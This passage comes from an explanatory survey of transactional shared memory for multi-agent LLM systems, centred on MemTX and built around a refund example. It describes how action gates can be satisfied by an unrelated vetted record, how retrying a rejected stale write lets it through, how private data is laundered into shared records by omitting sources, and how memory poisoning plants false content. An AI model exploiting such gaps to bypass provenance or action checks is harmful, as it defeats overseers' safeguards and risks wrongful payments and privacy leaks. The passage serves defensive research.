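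*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate system with a very similar name. It accepts a stored value only if every word appears in the cited source passage in the same order, regardless of the writer's confidence. On held-out examples, it accepted all 60 supported values and rejected all 179 corrupted ones. A simpler rule that required 60% of the words to match accepted all 179 corrupted values.

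The researchers corrupted the values by inserting negations, reordering words or substituting text from outside the source, and the rule is well suited to catching these changes. It would do worse at catching a dropped negation. If the source reads "841 is not eligible" and the agent stores "eligible", the rule accepts the stored value because every word of it is in the source. Cui and colleagues also note that matching a source doesn't make the source true.

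### What the action gate requires

MemTX consults the gate only before irreversible calls. Let *D* be the number of tentative records that are pending outside the transaction's snapshot, and *A* the number of action-safe records inside it. The gate allows the call if and only if:

*D* = 0, and either the tier is below external-action or *A* ≥ 1

The weak form of the gate checks only the condition on *D* and applies to transactions below the external-action tier. The strong form also checks the condition on *A* for external-action transactions. When the gate refuses a call, it returns the reason so that the agent can commit or abort its draft, or resolve a conflict, before trying again.

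Neither condition depends on what the action is about, so a colleague's draft about order 112 is enough to make *D* positive and block the refund on order 841. The main test cases had at most three agents and four turns, so they don't show how often this would delay work in a busy store.

The gate can also miss a wrong belief that the agent never commits. MemTX failed six of 56 harder tests in a scripted run. In four of those six, a polluted tool result led to an irreversible action before there was any commit for the gate to inspect.

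### An unrelated record can open the gate

The condition on *A* requires only that the snapshot contain an action-safe record, even if that record has nothing to do with the refund. Suppose the store contains one such record, the delivery address for order 112. A customer writes that a colleague has already approved a refund on order 841, and the agent accepts this without looking up the order or staging a record. It opens an external-action transaction and requests the refund. No drafts are pending, so *D* = 0. The snapshot contains the address for order 112, so *A* = 1. The gate allows the payment, although nobody has checked anything about order 841.

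Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit and found an example of it. In one scripted case, an agent tried to copy private content into a shared record and then act on it. MemTX did not let the agent commit the copy. But once the store contained action-safe records, even unrelated ones, the gate no longer blocked the action that followed.

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, use a much stricter standard. An action *a* has a set of requirements *R*(*a*), and it counts as supported only if the agent has established every one of them beforehand:

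Supported(*a*) ⇔ every *r* in *R*(*a*) is established before *a*

The evidence must also concern the right target. If an agent is about to refund charge C2, the amount of charge C1 doesn't count as evidence, even if the two amounts are equal. MemTX requires at least one vetted record of any kind, while this standard requires vetted evidence for each thing the action depends on.

Agents often act before they have the evidence they need. Lin and colleagues tested five models, each with two sets of control software. In single-action tasks, agents acted before the evidence was complete in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which they tried to act. Once the evidence was complete, nine of the ten combinations of model and software acted correctly at least 93% of the time. In a further experiment with three of the models, the researchers made a decisive record unavailable, and the agents still acted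 in about half of the runs.

However, Lin and colleagues wrote the requirements for each task themselves and used them to grade agents afterwards. A live gate would need a list of requirements for every tool, and AMV-Guard's results show how much harm a few missing entries can cause.

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that traces the memories an agent retrieved in support of a proposed action back to their sources. The gate then requires a trust score of 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for most actions and 0.85 for high-risk ones. On 2,700 simulated tasks, removing the gate raised unsafe actions from 1.52% to 27.00% and barely changed success on harmless tasks. The simulator supplied labels identifying private, untrusted or withdrawn sources, and a real memory store might not have these labels.

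Even this gate doesn't check every fact the action needs. It compares the threshold with the highest trust score among the supporting memories, so one well-trusted memory can be enough to allow the action if none of them has a flagged source. In tests designed around risky actions, the gate allowed 41 of 450 actions that it should have stopped.

### What the machine check covers

Li and colleagues used software to check two invariants, which are rules that must hold in every situation the program can reach. The first is that the gate allows an irreversible call exactly when its conditions are met. The second is that after a record is withdrawn, MemTX repairs the memory by deactivating everything derived from that record and logs any actions based on it. They also checked a corollary, that no committed or action-safe record has a revoked ancestor.

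One test ran the program through 10,000 random sequences of operations, covering all four risk tiers. A second test covered every possible sequence within a small model with four records, three simultaneous transactions, two risk tiers and up to ten steps. Counting states that differed only in interchangeable labels as one, the second test reached 5,530,160 distinct states, and none broke a rule.

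An earlier run of the checks revealed that the program sometimes failed to repair derived records when an agent aborted a transaction, and the researchers fixed this. They tested the working program rather than a simplified description of it, so the result applies to the code that agents would use. But the exhaustive search covered only up to four records and ten steps, so it can't rule out errors that require more of either.

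The larger limit is that the invariants don't require a committed value to be true or the facts behind a given action to have been vetted. If the order system wrongly lists 841 as eligible, the false record can pass every check, become action-safe and lead to a refund without breaking either invariant. The refund based on the address for order 112 doesn't break them either, because the first invariant repeats the gate's own conditions. The software therefore verified only that the gate works as designed.

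He and Yu (2026) make the same distinction formally in *Stored Is Not Supported*. A system may have admitted a record to its store, authenticated its source and found enough evidence to satisfy its policy, but none of these implies that the record is true. A lack of support doesn't make a record false either, so a refund agent that treats every quarantined claim as false will turn away some customers who are owed money.

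### The price of strict gating

In the main tests with language models, Li and colleagues used only low-risk and medium-risk transactions because the test stores were "cold", meaning that their records hadn't yet become action-safe. The strong form of the gate therefore never applied in these tests.

At the external-action tier, an agent working with a cold store can't see the older records, and the gate blocks every irreversible call. To refund order 841, the agent would have to look up the order again and commit the result in an external-action transaction. It would then open a second transaction, whose snapshot would include the new action-safe record, and request the refund there.

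Li and colleagues measured the loss in correct completions by forcing every transaction into the external-action tier. They compared a cold store with a "matured" one, in which the existing committed records counted as action-safe. The table shows the share of the 56 harder cases that each model completed correctly.

| Model | Ordinary tiers | Strictest tier, cold store | Strictest tier, matured store |
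|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.5% | 60.7% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.6% | 30.4% | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 87.5% | 60.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 91.1% | 64.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.9% | 62.5% | 92.9% |

With a cold store, every model lost 13 to 17 of the 56 cases. Losses were smaller on the 90 main cases, where Qwen3-8B lost eight and some stronger models lost almost none because they found the information again and committed it. With a matured store, the strictest tier caused almost no losses.

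It also added almost no protection. Once a snapshot contains one action-safe record, every action satisfies *A* ≥ 1, whatever it is about. The comparison leaves out what it takes to mature a store, because the researchers gave the records their new status without having agents earn it.

A company could reserve the strictest tier for tasks that need it. Li and colleagues tried this with the 26 main cases and 20 harder ones whose instructions named an irreversible tool. With a cold store, models lost at most four of the main cases. On the harder cases, the four stronger models did as well as before or gained up to three cases, because the gate blocked some harmful actions. Qwen2.5-14B, the weakest model on these cases, lost six of them.

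How often a strict gate stops an agent from acting also depends on whether the agent can gather the missing evidence. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) simulated a gate that lists the possible states of the world that fit the evidence and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. For order 841, one possible state might be that another team has already paid the refund. Acting on the most plausible state led to unsafe actions in 41.2% of episodes. The gate cut this to 2.5%, but it declined or postponed action in 52.8% of episodes when the agent had no way to check facts. Allowing one well-chosen check cut the share of declined or postponed actions to 2.4% of episodes and left unsafe actions almost unchanged at 2.6%.

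The simulation used no language model, and every check gave a correct answer. The true state was always among the three to six candidates. When Akewar and Ranjan left the true state out in about 10% of episodes, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%, because the gate could approve an action that was safe in every candidate state but harmful in the true one.

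## Conflicting updates and late rewrites

A gate can only check the values in the memory store, so if two writes disagree about order 841 and the wrong one survives, the refund may go through on a record that looks freshly updated. Memory systems commonly keep the latest write or, as Li and colleagues note, ask a language model to merge the two. Both methods can go wrong in ordinary situations.

### Slow writers, drafts and disagreeing sources

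Under last-writer-wins, the rule that the latest write stands, a slow process can undo a supervisor's correction. For example, a process reads order 841 as "eligible" at 10:00, the supervisor changes the record to "not eligible" at 10:02, and the process overwrites the correction with "eligible" at 10:05.

A single writer can cause the same problem if its messages arrive out of order. The order system might send "eligible" at 10:00 and "not eligible" at 10:02, but the first message gets stuck in a queue until 10:03. A store that keeps the last message to arrive ends up with "eligible", while one that goes by the sender's timestamps correctly keeps "not eligible". *Semantic Conflict Model for Collaborative Data Structures* (2026) defines last-writer-wins by the sender's timestamps, and notes that the rule can silently overwrite a value before anyone has read it. Timestamps don't help with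 the slow process, because it dates its write 10:05.

A language model asked to merge the two values is given "not eligible" as the stored value and "eligible" as the new write. These records would look the same whether the shop had changed its decision or the write was late. The model will probably choose the value with the newer date, because dates strongly influenced the larger models in Hu and Ramachandran's experiments.

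A dirty read can do damage without any competing write. At 10:00 an agent drafts "841 eligible" while it waits for the warehouse to confirm that the jacket came back. At 10:01 a second agent reads the draft and pays the refund. At 10:02 the warehouse reports an empty box, and the first agent deletes its draft. Last-writer-wins and a model merge have nothing to resolve, because there was only one value. The memory store ends up correct, but the refund has already been paid. Hiding drafts from other agents prevents this.

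Two sources can also disagree when neither is late. At 10:00 the order system reports that 841 is eligible, and at 10:01 the returns desk reports that it isn't, because the customer had the sleeves altered. Last-writer-wins keeps the returns desk's value, which is right, but it would have kept the other one if the messages had arrived in the opposite order. A language model can read the reasons, but it may not give the same answer twice. If it picks "eligible" with probability *p* each time, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% for *p* = 0.9. *TOKI* (Wang, 2026) tested five setups that asked a model afresh each time, and their verdicts differed in 17% to 20% of repeated trials on average.

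Lost updates also occur in real agent software. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gave four agents a shared memory block in Letta, the successor to MemGPT, and asked them all to add a step to a plan at the same time. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared without an error message. Letta warns about this in its documentation and advises giving each agent its own section. Khan also reproduced a bug in ByteDance's deer-flow, in which a to-do list vanished at the end of a run because a later step overwrote it with an empty value. These losses affected plans and lists rather than payments.

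### Four rules and where they fail

Resolving conflicting updates by arrival order is simple, but it fails whenever a write is late. The main alternatives are to resolve them by when each value was true, by who supplied it, or by asking a person to decide.

If one record lists order 841 as eligible for a refund until 31 May and another lists it as ineligible from 1 June, both can be right, and the store should keep both. This works only if the dates are correct. If a supervisor withdraws the refund on 20 May but enters 20 June as the start date, the two periods don't overlap, so the store detects no conflict, and an agent pays the refund on 25 May. When the periods do overlap, the store can detect the conflict, but the dates don't determine which record is right.

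Ranking sources by authority lets a supervisor's decision override an agent's guess, but it fails when the more trusted source is wrong. For example, the order system may have an authority of 0.9 and the returns desk's tool 0.7, even though only the returns desk has seen the altered jacket.

A person can settle cases that no rule covers, but may have no more information than the software. A supervisor who looks at the same order page will see "eligible" and confirm it, and the customer has an interest in getting the refund. Waiting for a reply also delays refunds that customers are owed.

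### How MemTX combines the rules

When an agent tries to commit a record, MemTX looks for rival values of the same attribute, such as the refund eligibility of order 841. It then applies these tests in order:

1. If the validity periods don't overlap, both records stand.
2. If another writer committed the rival after the agent's transaction took its snapshot, MemTX rejects the new write as late, whatever its source.
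3. Otherwise, the source with the higher authority wins.
4. If two different sources have equal authority, MemTX quarantines the new record for a person to review.

In the slow-process example, the snapshot dates from 10:00 and the supervisor's correction from 10:02, so the write at 10:05 fails the second test. The order of the tests matters because the late value may come from a highly trusted source, and it would then replace the correction if authority were tested first.

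The first test fails in the case of the wrong start date, and the third fails when the order system has been given wrong information. The second can reject a correct write. Suppose a supervisor opens a transaction at 10:00 and reviews the order carefully. At 10:02 an agent confuses 841 with 814 and commits "not eligible". At 10:05 the supervisor commits "eligible", and MemTX rejects it as late. The supervisor can try again in a new transaction and prevail because of their higher authority, so a system can't simply ban retries.

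Under the fourth test, if two equally trusted systems disagree, MemTX quarantines the incoming record. The older record presumably stays committed, so agents could keep acting on an outdated value while the correction waits for review.

### TOKI and the losing value

Wang's TOKI is "bitemporal", meaning it stores two periods for each fact. Valid time is when the fact holds in the world, and system time is when the store treated it as current. Two facts contradict each other if they have the same subject and attribute, different values, and overlapping valid times. In Wang's example, a patient's record lists penicillin from March, and a later writer records amoxicillin in April.

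TOKI offers four operators, which are rules for choosing between two contradictory facts. Last-writer-wins picks amoxicillin because it came later. An evidence-weighted merge picks the fact with the higher confidence. The third waits for a clinician to confirm, and the fourth looks up the answer in a policy table, such as a hospital's list of approved drugs.

Each operator also specifies how strictly the database must separate simultaneous transactions, because snapshots alone don't prevent every conflict. Suppose the order system lists 841 as eligible with confidence 0.8, and the returns desk lists it as ineligible with confidence 0.7. One process reads both and saves "eligible" as the current answer. Meanwhile, another lowers the order system's confidence to 0.5. They write to different records, so a snapshot system lets both commit, and the saved answer no longer matches the evidence.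 Preventing this requires serializable transactions, whose results must be the same as if they had run one at a time in some order.

When two facts conflict, TOKI keeps the losing one in an audit row, a history entry that ordinary searches skip. It also logs each verdict from a language model and reuses it if the same question recurs. With the log, verdicts never changed in 245 repeated trials. Wang compared TOKI with six existing memory systems, partly from their published designs and partly by running their code. Each had at least one of the faults that TOKI prevents, and five could permanently lose the overwritten fact.

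None of this ensures that the correct fact takes precedence. Under TOKI's last-writer-wins operator, the slow process still replaces the supervisor's correction, which moves to an audit row where the refund agent won't see it. A logged verdict can also be consistently wrong. Li and colleagues add that TOKI doesn't track which other records depend on a fact, so it can't repair them if that fact is false.

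### Khan's check before a write

Khan's system deals with changes that happen while a model is composing its output. In the main example, a flight-booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting the request. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June, but the agent still books the flight for 14 June.

Khan calls this stale generation. It occurs when one agent reads a record, another agent writes a different value to it, and the first agent then commits its own work:

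*t*(read) < *t*(other agent's write) < *t*(commit)

A snapshot alone doesn't prevent this, so the system must either lock the record until the agent finishes or check before committing that nothing the agent read has changed. If the check fails, the agent must redo the work.

Khan used proof software to verify that both methods prevent stale generation. Unlike MemTX's exhaustive search, these proofs aren't limited to small cases, but they assume that the underlying locks work correctly. In a stress test with GPT-4o-mini, checking at the commit required about one repeated generation for each rejected attempt, so it added little work when conflicts were rare.

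One version skipped the check for operations that wrote nothing to the store, and stale generation still occurred in 3% of sessions in one workload. In those sessions, an agent read an old version of a ticket and passed its conclusions on without writing them to the store. This version could also miss a refund agent that read an outdated eligibility record and called the payment tool without writing anything to memory.

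The check covers only records in the shared store. If the slow process got "eligible" from the order system, the check would miss the supervisor's change to the memory record, because the process never read that record. Rejecting a commit also doesn't undo a payment or an email that the agent has already sent.

The check also detects that values differ, but not whether the difference matters. When Khan replaced the old values with the new ones and asked the agents again, a reviewer changed its decision every time, but an editor that wrote its own text regardless of the values never did. Khan found no stale generation in 600 recorded runs from existing agent frameworks. Few of those runs had agents reading and writing shared records in a way that could cause it, so the result is weak evidence about systems that do.

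### A duplicate filter that rejects corrections

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, their own commercial memory service, in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. When two records give different values for an attribute that can have only one, MemClaw marks the older record as outdated and links the newer one to it. It did this correctly in all 90 test runs where both records were stored.

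But a filter for near-duplicates rejected 206 of the 400 writes before MemClaw checked them for contradictions. "Order 841 is eligible" and "order 841 is not eligible" are nearly identical as text, so the filter can mistake a correction for a copy and leave the old value in place. Some of the rejections came from repetitive test sentences, and the researchers couldn't separate the two causes. For writes with a structured subject, attribute and value, they suggest checking for contradictions first or making the duplicate filter less strict.

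MemClaw also checks for contradictions only after a write is stored, and in tests it resolved them within about six seconds. During that time, an agent could read the old value and act on it. The tests didn't include a late write that overwrites a correction, but a rule that favours the newer record would presumably accept it. Margalit and colleagues tested only their own service.

### When a rejected write comes back

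When MemTX rejects a write, it returns the reason to the agent, and agents often retry. Suppose the store has no record yet of whether order 841 is eligible. The order system has an authority of 0.9 and the returns desk's tool has 0.7.

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | An agent opens a transaction and gets "eligible" from the order system | Snapshot taken |
| 10:02 | The returns desk commits "not eligible" | Accepted |
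| 10:05 | The agent tries to commit "eligible" | Rejected as late |
| 10:06 | The agent opens a new transaction with the same value | New snapshot includes "not eligible" |
| 10:07 | The agent tries to commit "eligible" again | Accepted on authority |

The agent has no new information on the second attempt, but the returns desk's record is now older than the snapshot. The write therefore passes the lateness test, and the outcome depends only on authority. If the correction had come from a source with an authority above 0.9, the retry would have failed too.

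Li and colleagues found this problem in one group of their harder tests. On three of the five models, none of the nine methods kept out any of the stale values. These methods included MemTX and the researchers' own versions of TOKI and Khan's system. On GPT-5.5, MemTX rejected the stale writes and completed the tasks. Most groups in this suite have only four trap cases, so the result shows that the weakness exists but not how common it would be in practice.

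The overall success score didn't reveal the problem because it doesn't measure whether a method rejected the stale values. A method could therefore pass these tasks and still leave the wrong value in memory for a later agent to use.

Khan's check has the same weakness in principle. After a rejection, the agent rereads the record and sees "not eligible". If it ignores this and writes "eligible" again, the check passes, because the record hasn't changed since the second read.

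### What would close the gap

Li and colleagues conclude that information about a value's origin has to stay with it until an agent acts on it. For late writes, one way to do this would be to change which time the second test uses. MemTX currently rejects a write if

*t*(snapshot) < *t*(rival's commit)

A retry moves the snapshot from 10:00 to 10:06, but the agent's evidence still dates from 10:00. The test could instead reject a write if

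*t*(evidence) < *t*(rival's commit)

The retry at 10:07 would then also fail. The supervisor in the earlier example could still correct the agent's mistake by looking at the order again, which would provide newer evidence. But the agent could also look it up again, and if the order system still wrongly returned "eligible", that evidence would be new too and authority would again determine the outcome. The change would stop retries without new evidence, but it wouldn't resolve real disagreements between sources.

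The software would also have to record the time of the evidence rather than rely on the agent for it, because agents don't reliably report where information came from. In another set of tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 copied private content into a shared summary without naming the source, so the check on sources had nothing to examine. The MAP-Graph gate by Wang and colleagues traces memories to their sources when an agent acts, but its experiments cleared the memory between tasks, so they don't show whether this works across sessions.

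Even recorded sources can mislead if a system fetches a claim and its source separately. Qiu and Chen (2026) found in *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory* that an update between the two reads can pair a claim with a different version of its source. For order 841, an agent might read the old "eligible" entry with a newly updated order page and conclude that the entry was current. When they locked the memory during the read, or checked afterwards that it hadn't changed, the claim and source matched in all 24,020 reads during ordinary updates.

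Retries would also be safer if agents knew what had changed. *CoAgent* (2026) describes two agents working on the same group of servers, the first of which changed a setting that the second had relied on. With an ordinary check at the end, the second agent learned only that there was a conflict, so it threw away about 32 seconds of work and started again. With CoAgent, it reread the changed setting, worked out which part of its work was affected, and fixed that part with a single command. This is one case study, and the method depends on the agent judging the change correctly.

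A system can also check the reasons for an action just before carrying it out. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an £80 refund that an agent proposes when the limit is £100. The refund can still go ahead if the customer's name changes or the limit falls to £90, but not if the limit falls to £50 or another worker has already paid it. The paper's system, ATR, stores the conditions that justify each pending action and rechecks only those that a change affects.

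In 210,000 simulated runs covering 15 kinds of change, ATR always allowed or blocked the action as the developers had specified. The developers also had to define the conditions. For order 841, a condition requiring the order to be eligible would stop the refund only if ATR checked eligibility against a reliable source. If ATR checked the memory record after a successful retry, it would find "eligible" and allow the payment.

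## Errors that spread through summaries and derived records

Rules for conflicting updates determine which value of a record is kept. But by the time a wrong value is rejected, other records, such as a customer profile or a weekly summary, may already repeat it. Because these are separate records, a rule that compares conflicting values for the eligibility of order 841 does not check them.

### One wrong lookup, six things to repair

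Suppose a bug in the order system makes the lookup tool report order 841 as eligible for a refund. On Monday an agent stores that result. Overnight, one job writes "refund due on 841" in the customer's profile, and another writes a team summary that lists three refunds due this week. On Tuesday a second agent reads the profile and notes that the shop owes this customer £60. Because of the note, it reserves that amount in the refund budget and emails the customer that the money is on its way. On Wednesday somebody fixes the bug, and a supervisor withdraws the first agent's record.

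A derivation graph links each record to the summaries, profiles and actions built on it. The table lists the links in this example, along with the repair MemTX prescribes for each item.

| Item | Built on | Repair in MemTX |
|---|---|---|
| First agent's record: 841 is eligible | the lookup result | revoke |
| Customer profile: refund due on 841 | first agent's record | quarantine for rebuilding |
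| Team summary: three refunds due | first agent's record and two other orders | quarantine for rebuilding |
| Second agent's note: £60 owed | customer profile | revoke |
| £60 reserved in the budget | second agent's note | compensate |
| Email to the customer | second agent's note | log as leaked |

The supervisor has dealt with one of the six items. The profile and the summary were derived directly from the withdrawn record, but the note is two steps removed from it, and the reservation and the email are three. A repair that covered only the profile and the summary would miss the note, and a third agent could pay the £60 on the basis of the note alone.

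Without the links, the memory store has no record that these items have lost their basis. A search for "refund 841" still returns the profile and the note, and both have later dates than the lookup. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem, in which a profile claim stays active after the system removes the interaction that supported it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) extends the point to reusable procedures that an agent learned from a faulty episode.

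Searching for the copies by hand is unreliable because summaries drop details. The team summary may list "three refunds" without order numbers, so a search for order 841 won't find it. Ding and colleagues note that condensing records can delete the identifier a later action needs. They also note that researchers have studied how to revise a record but not how to propagate the revision.

### Repair by type

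When somebody revokes a record in MemTX, the program follows the recorded links to everything built on it, directly or indirectly. Li and colleagues explain that it then revokes derived beliefs, such as the second agent's note, and quarantines summaries, profiles, search index entries and shared copies until an agent rebuilds them from the remaining sources. Quarantining the team summary is better than deleting it, because the other two refunds on it may be genuine.

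MemTX marks reversible actions for compensation and logs irreversible ones as "leaked", meaning that a bad belief has already had an effect outside the system. The shop could use the log to find which customer received a false promise. MemTX doesn't carry out the compensation itself. It records that somebody has to release the £60, but undoing outside effects is a separate problem.

According to Li and colleagues, this repair starts when an agent aborts a transaction or somebody revokes a committed record. Replacing a record with a newer value doesn't start it. If the supervisor had just committed "not eligible", the old record would have become superseded, and by this description the profile would have stayed in force. A company using MemTX would therefore need to make sure people revoke false records instead of only overwriting them.

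MemTX also leaves the rebuilding to the agents. Two of the six harder tests it failed in the scripted run involved the longest chains of derived records. In both, MemTX withdrew everything it should have, but the final belief was not rebuilt within the test's limit. This is safer than leaving the error in place, but a customer owed money would still have to wait.

### Removing dependents or re-evaluating them

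Khan's system, as Li and colleagues describe it, removes everything that depends on a withdrawn operation, which can discard correct records. Suppose the second agent's note was based on both the profile and a manager's message granting the customer £60 as a gesture of goodwill. Removing the note because the profile was wrong would also remove its record of the £60, which the shop still owes.

The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) would keep such a note. Before removing a derived record, it checks whether the record's links also lead back to a trusted source that the error didn't affect, such as a user's message or another tool's result. The check is deliberately lenient and only requires that a link exist, so a message that merely asked someone to look into the £60 might also prevent the note's removal. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark with 1,604 questions about criminal,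 medical and financial case files, includes a task on identifying which conclusions still hold after a fact is withdrawn.

MemTX revokes every derived belief, even one with independent support, and an agent has to establish the belief again. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) similarly describes a system that first withdraws everything affected, then returns rebuilt items to service once they pass validation. An item can return only if the items it depends on have also returned. Rebuilding costs money, so the method also calculates which items are worth rebuilding.

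Orogat and Mansour (2026), in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, propose that when a fact changes, the facts that depend on it should be re-evaluated instead of withdrawn. In their example, the deadline of a website project moves from 15 March to 20 April, so its milestones may have to move too. Their prototype, MemState, groups facts into topics. It connects two topics with an "extension" link if a change in one can require a change in the other, and with an "association" link if they are only related. When a fact changes, MemState follows the extension links from its topic, flags the topics they lead to, checks whether those need revising, and keeps the old values as history.

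This avoids discarding a milestone that turns out to be fine. But MemState re-evaluates in the background, so an agent might read order 841's profile after the correction and before the review. For a refund, withdrawing the profile before reviewing it seems better, because a short delay does less harm than a wrong payment. Orogat and Mansour built the prototype to show that the design is feasible and report no measurements of how well it works.

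Li and colleagues tested their own version of MemState on the 90 main cases, where it scored about 92% on "rollback recall", the share of required withdrawals that a method carries out. MemTX scored 100% with four of the five language models and 96% with the other. Methods without repair scored 83%, but this probably overstates what they can do. Exactly one sixth of the cases test chains of derived records, so a method that withdraws nothing would score 83% if all the remaining cases counted as passes.

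*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps every record but changes how agents may use it. When a new fact replaces an old one, PACMI marks the claims based on the old fact as "needs verification" and the decisions that used those claims as "historical only". If a hotel sells out, an earlier recommendation to book it remains available to someone who asks what the agent recommended last week. The idea comes from the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, programs that stored the reasons for each belief and withdrew the belief when those reasons no longer held.

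In a test with 300 questions, PACMI gave 3 wrong answers. It gave 11 when the researchers stopped it from passing changes on to dependent records, but the difference could be due to chance. They also supplied the links between old records in advance, so the test doesn't show whether a system could find them. A record marked "needs verification" still appears in searches, ranked only slightly lower. That may be enough for answering questions, but a refund agent would also need a check that blocks it from acting on such records.

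### A rebuilt record can be wrong too

Rebuilding and re-evaluation help only if the system produces the right replacement. In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured whether the replacement was right separately from whether the system noticed the change. In their main example, an assistant stores a list of the user's "important contacts", which the user has defined as people with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period. The user later changes the definition.

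One version of the test memory never detected such changes, and 7.5% of the affected values it gave afterwards were correct. Another version detected nearly all of them and had a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, recalculate each affected value, but only 6.7% were correct. Detecting the changes didn't improve accuracy here because the model couldn't do the calculation.

All four open models in the study correctly rebuilt at most 25% of the changed values that depended on a user's definition, while an exact calculation got at least 91% right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.8% right when it could see every relevant record, but 50.0% when it saw only a selection of them. Reading every record took up to 44,357 tokens per value. Having the model write a small program to compute the value from structured records used fewer tokens and closed most of the gap.

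The team summary's "three refunds due this week" is this type of value because a rule determines which refunds to count. A program can recount the refunds after the supervisor's correction, while a small model that rewrites the sentence may well get the number wrong. Copying a single fact is easier, and three of the four models were nearly as accurate as the exact calculation on values they could read directly from a record.

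Xu and colleagues also tested a memory that checked for changes only in the records the model had cited as its sources. It missed 16.9% of changed values after ordinary changes to the records and 32.4% after changes to the definitions. Most misses came from new records. For example, if a fourth refund falls due, the team summary is wrong even though none of the three orders it cites has changed. Citations worked much better for deletions, because the deleted record was among those cited. They should therefore help most when a company withdraws a polluted record, and less when new facts make a summary incomplete.

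### Private facts in shared records

Derived records can spread private information as well as errors. Permission laundering works because a paraphrase of private content is a new record with its own permissions, so the original's restrictions don't automatically apply to it.

Li and colleagues give an example from lending. A loan applicant's credit history and bank statements are private to the underwriting team. A credit analyst agent reads both and drafts an internal assessment, which is allowed. A second agent, which handles relations with partner companies, is then asked for a risk score to show an outside lender. It derives the score from the two private records and tries to commit it as a shared record. Each step looks reasonable by itself, but together they would give an outsider conclusions drawn from the applicant's bank statements.

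MemTX blocks the score because the second agent has declared both private records as sources. When an agent commits a record, MemTX compares the record's audience with that of its sources and rejects a shared record that has a private source. On the main test cases, MemTX enforced the permission rules every time with four of the five models. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, it enforced them in 88.9% of cases, the same rate as methods without this check.

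### When the agent doesn't name its source

The check can compare a record only with the sources the agent declares. If the partner relations agent had typed "high-risk applicant" into a shared record and left the source field empty, MemTX would have treated the entry as an ordinary new claim. GPT-5.5 left out the source in one group of the harder tests, where agents copy private content into a shared summary and then act on it. Every model failed every case in this group under all nine memory designs that Li and colleagues tested. The group has only a few cases, but the results suggest that better models won't solve the problem on their own.

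A missing link also leaves errors unrepaired. If the second agent doesn't declare that its note about the £60 came from the profile, MemTX will quarantine the profile and the summary but miss the note, the reservation and the email, which the supervisor also has to repair. The exhaustive check of the software doesn't reveal this gap, because it verifies only that repair follows the recorded links.

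A system could look for dependencies after the fact. *TRACE* (2026) treats each possible dependency as a hypothesis and has a model check it against the original observations. A shared topic isn't enough to establish a dependency. For example, a later conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate a travel plan, but a confirmed change of destination can. This approach needs no declared sources, but it depends on the model's judgement.

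Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, instead have the software record the links. When an agent writes a record, MemLineage treats everything the agent had just retrieved as a possible source, whether or not the agent names it. Each link has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how much the source influenced the new record. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted material to 3 for outside material, and a new record *c* takes the worst level among its strongly linked sources *p*:

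trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ* }

The threshold *τ* determines which links count. Agents can still read a record with untrusted ancestry and use it to answer questions, but a gate blocks sensitive actions that rely on it.

In the simplest setting, every retrieved item gets a weight of 1. This catches undeclared copying but creates many false links. If an agent reads twenty records before writing a note, all twenty count as its sources. Ouyang and Hou use the links only to block actions. If a company also used them for repair, an error in any of the twenty records would put the note in quarantine.

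A second model can estimate the weights instead, but then long chains may break. Suppose the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one is 30% weaker. The fifth has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, MemLineage ignores that link and treats the last record as trusted because no strong sources remain. MemLineage also fails if the agent declares no source and the software detected no retrieval. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on records without known sources, but in the tests it also blocked a legitimate email that a user had requested through a stored note.

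Deliberate memory poisoning enters by the same path as honest errors. An attacker places false content in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a document, and the agent stores it during ordinary work, sometimes through an automatic summary. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents typically store whatever the model decides to write without checking it, and that models can't reliably tell which source a statement came from. In their tests of two agents running the same model, an average of 50% of attempts got false content into memory, and about 41% of those entries later influenced the agent's behaviour. In a small scripted test, MemLineage blocked all three types of poisoning that Ouyang and Hou tried. But its labels show only where a record came from, so if a company classes its order system as trusted, a wrong or outdated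 "eligible" from that system will keep its trusted label in the profile, in the second agent's note and in the request to pay the refund.

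## Nine memory designs tested on the same corrupted stores

Source labels, rules for conflicting writes, action gates and repair of derived records each stop some wrongful refunds and miss others. Li and colleagues tested what these measures achieve together by running MemTX and eight other memory designs on the same corrupted stores. They counted both wrongful refunds and wrong records.

### Traps, controls and refunds

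Each case starts with a small memory store that Li and colleagues wrote. One to three agents then read and write shared records and call tools for up to four turns. A trap for order 841 might start with a supervisor's record that the order is not eligible. One agent then tries to write an older "eligible" status, and another handles the customer's request for money.

The main suite has 90 such cases from ten fields, including travel, finance, medicine and online shopping. Of these, 60 are traps, in which something corrupts the store, and 30 are controls, which contain only legitimate work. Each of the six kinds of corruption that MemTX targets has ten traps and five controls. A second suite has 56 harder cases, 40 of them traps. Most of these traps combine two problems, such as a late write and an action based on it, and six involve chains of four or five derived records.

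In a further test with 24 refund episodes, Li and colleagues replay each design's committed beliefs and measure how often an irreversible action uses a wrong value. They call this rate downstream harm.

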